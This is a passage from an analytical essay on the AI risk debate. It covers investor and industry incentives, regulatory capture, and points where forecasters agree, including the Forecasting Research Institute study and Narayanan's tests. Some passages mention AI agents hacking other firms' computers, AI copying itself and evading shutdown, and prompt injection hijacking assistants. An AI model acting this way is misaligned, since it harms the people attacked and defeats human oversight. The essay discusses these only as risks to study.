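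Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while America negotiated with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that no superintelligence was coming and that the real danger was "technofascists".

Wang defended Meta's record by citing its decision to delay a model for months and Mark Zuckerberg's call for every company to use most of its computing power to serve customers. Such a rule would slow self-improving AI, but it would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve and trails OpenAI and Anthropic in research.

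### What AI companies gain

Investors pay for a company's future profits, so they pay more if they expect it to build something that can do most human work. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November shows how much that expectation is worth. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. The valuation was therefore about 46 times a year's revenue at that rate, which makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth.

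Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion. The company had already begun to list when Amodei published his September essay, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the resulting tension between his warning and his business. Alberto mentions readers who dismissed the essay as a marketing ploy, though he took it at face value.

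But alarm about AI benefits a company when people believe that AI will soon be immensely powerful and that this company can build it safely. If people believed that nobody could build it safely, governments might shut the company down. Amodei's public position fits Anthropic's interests quite well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Quartz made a similar point about an earlier Amodei essay on AI's dangers, saying that it also read "as a positioning statement".

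The timing of Amodei's second essay is evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He published this 11 days after the listing, when talk of legal limits could only frighten new shareholders. He also claims Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

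The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus deserve less weight. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the company told investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. American companies can be sued for hiding serious risks from investors, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted these warnings included whatever its executives believed.

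### Chip makers, safety groups and sceptics

Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so a strict limit on training could cost it a lot of money. Huang, who resigned in November according to NVIDIA, has accused others of having such motives. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that cybersecurity companies were stirring up fear to sell products, and asks "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" His own denials may also have a commercial motive. Nvidia also invested in Anthropic when it listed, as did the chip makers AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. As long as nobody limits the industry, Nvidia can profit from Amodei's success while its chief executive ridicules his forecasts.

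Both camps spend money on politics. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Politicians can also gain votes. Khaleej Times reports that AI arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres do very well in the midterm elections.

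Safety groups also gain from alarm, because frightened donors give more and frightened officials ask for advice. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that the study of existential risk grew with the technology industry's money and supports its ambitions. He is right about some of the money, but he doesn't show that it changed the researchers' conclusions.

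The financial connection between Anthropic and AI safety groups may soon become much closer. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $120 billion at the listing price. If even a small part goes to AI safety, many groups that criticise the company will have income that depends on its share price. They might be reluctant to call for a ban that would make its shares worthless.

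Sceptics have something to lose too. A professor who has written books and lectured on why superintelligence is a fantasy would be embarrassed to change their mind, as would a forecaster famous for predicting 2027. Some sceptics also have money at stake. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he has founded a start-up to build an alternative, which investors have more reason to fund if he is right.

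### Does talk of inevitability serve the builders?

James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025 that talk of inevitable superintelligence serves the people building it. If it is bound to arrive, the only question left is who should build it first, and the companies already doing so look like the natural choice. According to an opinion article in ITWeb, firms that promise extraordinary abilities can also make themselves indispensable advisers on their own regulation. The article says these firms first asked for money because AI would cure diseases, and now cite its dangers as another reason to ask for more.

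This criticism works well against someone who says that America must race because superintelligence is coming anyway, but not against people who say that superintelligence is near and that governments can stop it, like the signatories of the October 2025 statement. They reject inevitability as firmly as O'Sullivan does. Even Wang called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable.

ITWeb also compares AI companies with tobacco firms, which fought public health measures, and with an oil producer whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. The tobacco and oil companies played down the harm their products did, so the comparison fits Huang, who sells the chips and puts the danger at zero, better than it fits Amodei.

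O'Sullivan and ITWeb both warn that distant dangers can draw attention away from present ones, such as surveillance and insecure software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their much more limited time.

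ITWeb argues more convincingly that when people say an AI has "gone rogue", they can forget who gave it internet access and who failed to supervise it. A company that lets its agents break into another firm's computers should not escape blame by describing the agents as almost superintelligent.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking strict rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. ITWeb raises almost the opposite concern, that large companies will use their influence to keep oversight weak.

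Sacks's version is plausible because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid most of this effect by exempting small developers, as New York did in its RAISE Act.

Other parts of Amodei's plan would help Anthropic more directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chip sales to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Both would weaken Chinese competitors. An agreement among American companies to slow down would also let each spend less on research without falling behind the others, much as a cartel would. Amodei acknowledges that some of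 this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. He also says it needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage".

Measures that benefit a company commercially can still be good policy. A speed limit on AI development, for example, could both prevent a catastrophe and protect the market leader. But the commercial benefit gives lawmakers a reason to examine each rule separately. Embedded evaluators are a burden on Anthropic with no obvious commercial benefit beyond its reputation, while limits on distillation would protect its profits even if AI turned out to be perfectly safe.

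### When an interest is a reason to discount

Some people have given up or risked money to warn about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Employees of AI companies also wrote a letter in 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for limits on their own work. They risked less than Coxon, because a limit on the whole industry needn't put their employers behind competitors, but many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if growth slowed.

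What a speaker stands to lose matters because a statement is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become extremely dangerous within two years. The invented figures below show how differently she should react to different speakers.

| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is near | Chance if it isn't | Her belief afterwards |
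|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from an executive whose company benefits from it | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A warning from an expert who gives up a fortune to make it | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| A denial from an executive who would lose from limits | 80% | 90% | 18% |

The executives' self-interested warning raises her belief only slightly, because they would probably say the same thing whether or not the danger were real, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. The figure most open to dispute is the expert's 5%, the chance of such a warning without any real danger. Giving up a fortune shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, especially if all their colleagues share the same beliefs. If that chance were 25%, her belief would rise only to 33%.

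Who gains from a claim matters much less when anyone can check it. If a company says its model solved a published test, other researchers can rerun the test. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased model or a survey of the company's own staff. METR's report on Anthropic falls between these cases, since independent researchers saw the data but the public did not.

Readers who can't check a company's data can at least ask which way the company would want to mislead them. Anthropic's incentive is unclear, because faster progress impresses investors but also brings the company closer to the threshold in its own safety policy and makes regulation more likely. ETV Bharat reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers who automatically discounted the company's figures as hype would have ended up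 further from the truth.

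## Where do the two sides agree, and what would change their minds?

In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team and the pair behind *AI as Normal Technology* agreed on most of what AI would do by 2029 and on several policies. They now disagree on part of this because one side has come to expect much stronger AI much sooner. Each side has said what observations would change its mind, but few of these have clearly been made, and those that would persuade one side often wouldn't do much to persuade the other.

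### The joint essay

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and drafted the essay that Lifland and colleagues published that November.

The essay uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, although the AI 2027 team thinks it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. Both also think that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. If it did arrive that soon, Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude that their view had failed.

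The teams made several predictions together:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and early that year the world will look much as it did in 2025.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The AI 2027 team only just agreed with the third. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

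Both teams want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger legal protection. They would not give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

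A government that followed this advice might notice an intelligence explosion in time, but it would still have to choose between the pause Lifland proposes and the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic is close to the kind of audit both teams asked for.

The main dispute is still whether automated research would lead quickly to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in a laboratory, for example by making language models bigger. The two sides also disagree about how long AI will keep making strange mistakes on simple errands. The AI 2027 team expects developers to fix this within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

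### The predictions a year later

The prediction about benchmarks is on course, and AI still seems unreliable at errands. Some of the essay's other expectations look weaker.

One was that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the agents had copied from public examples. But the five authors accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

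The essay also predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Anthropic's safety policy describes a doubling as dramatic, though readers may disagree.

Both teams thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In *AI #196* in late November, Zvi Mowshowitz treated Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as established and added that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One blogger's account doesn't settle whether the proof is correct. Even if it is, a mathematician worked on it with the AI, so it doesn't show that AI can make discoveries independently. Mathematics is also unusually suited to AI because it needs no experiments.

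The agreement that strong AGI was unlikely before 2029 has weakened the most. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think that TED-AI, a similar milestone, could well arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. But in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI to transform the world over decades, "not months or years". The two teams could find no strong disagreement about the near term in 2025, but they now have one, even though the prediction itself hasn't been proved wrong.

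### One benchmark, two readings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that an AI has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

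Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view sees AI going from almost complete failure to almost complete success on the test in six months, and expects other human advantages to disappear about as fast. Those who share Narayanan's view conclude that the test measured less than its name suggests. To them, an AI that could learn any new task as people do should be able to manage a stranger's diary, and its score shouldn't jump by 37 points when only the surrounding software changes.

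Both readings may be partly right, but the result doesn't favor either one because both teams had said it might happen. Their essay lists ARC-AGI-3 among the tests that AI could master by 2027 or 2028.

The two sides disagree about the size of the gap between a good benchmark score and useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap is so large that even superhuman scores on SWE-bench would not mean AI could start replacing software engineers. The AI 2027 team agrees the gap is important but thinks it is smaller. It considers some tests, such as RE-Bench, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Both sides would learn more from a trial that gives an AI tool to some workers and not others, since it measures useful work directly.

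### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree if they spent long enough listening to each other. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

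*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute chose 11 people for each side. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in its 2022 tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected all of them to put the chance above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

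Participants debated online and, every two weeks, had a video call with an opponent in which each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, both groups could describe the other's best arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
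| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4's release.

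Both groups expected the same level of AI capability this century, but their estimates of when AI would take over from people differed by four centuries. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one of them thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

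The institute also looked for "cruxes", questions that can be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested the most promising. One good crux, by the study's standards, was whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of this at 35% and the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Her 20% would rise to 28% if it happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

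One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer, was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The year 2030 is also very early for a question about 2100. The study didn't examine what would happen if several cruxes came true together, which might close more of the gap. Its ranking of most questions is also uncertain because it had only 22 participants.

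For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Several often-debated questions had no effect on the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before an AI's release.

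### What Narayanan said would change his mind

Narayanan named several tests in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra for the magazine Asterisk in April 2025 (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Cotra asked him to imagine that 2025 or 2026 brought a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box and could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He replied, "That would definitely be a big shift."

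He said that when GPT-4 came out, people expected such assistants almost immediately. Developers then ran into half a dozen obstacles, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI. Overcoming all of these within a year or two, even for one application, would significantly change his assessment.

By early December 2026, no assistant had clearly passed this test. In February, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #154* that agents such as OpenClaw were not yet secure or reliable enough to run freely. The newsletter Platformer later tried Town, a start-up whose assistant reads a user's email and calendar but takes only "limited action". The technology writer M.G. Siegler found that SpaceXAI's Grok Bot was still in beta and mainly useful for work. These are impressions of a few products, not measurements of reliability. But by late November, Mowshowitz thought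 shopping by AI agents was rising rapidly.

The test could persuade Narayanan that he is wrong, but a poor assistant wouldn't reassure Cotra much. She worries that AI companies will use their models mainly for research and won't bother to perfect a personal assistant, because doing so would be much easier after an intelligence explosion.

The table adds other tests from the interview, from Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide and from the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

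| Observation | Who said it would move them | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose assistant works out of the box by the end of 2026 | Narayanan, April 2025 | Not clearly |
| An agent can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | Narayanan, April 2025 | No clear demonstration |
| Skills learned in games or simulations carry over to messy real tasks | Narayanan, April 2025 | Unclear |
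| AI companies let AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money | Narayanan, April 2025 | Partly |
| Better AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders | Narayanan, April 2025 | Unclear |
| AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | Partly, at most |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics in the study, 2023 | Not all three |
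| AI causes two disasters, the second deadlier than the first | Sceptics in the study, 2023 | No |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | Concerned group in the study, 2023 | No |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI development for at least six months | Concerned group in the study, 2023 | No |

The test about AI companies is the closest to being met. Narayanan said that evidence that people inside these companies broadly defer to AI would "substantially change" his views on much of what he and Cotra had discussed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But people still supervised that work, Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind those figures, and METR found that AI was mainly assisting researchers. Leading a research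 task also involves much less authority than controlling a company's money.

The test about cyberattacks may become clearer soon. In early December, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers. They were responding to recent advances that he considered serious but still unclear. An AI that could break common encryption would help attackers at first, but a warning gives defenders a chance to replace that encryption. Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure the balance between attack and defence, like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016.

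Kokotajlo's team has shown what changes its mind mostly by revising its forecasts. During 2025 it moved its dates for strong AGI later, because events were slower than expected and it had improved its model. In 2026 it moved its dates for related milestones earlier, most sharply after METR's report. These revisions are some evidence that the team responds to facts whether they favor earlier or later dates.

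A reader of the joint essay asked about a case in which AI automates 60% to 70% of AI research tasks, but people still have to supply the creative ideas. This case may be more informative than any assistant. If progress then settles at about twice its old pace, Kokotajlo's team will have a strong reason to predict later dates. If AI's own work keeps speeding up progress, Narayanan and Kapoor will be much closer to the condition they set for doubting their thesis.
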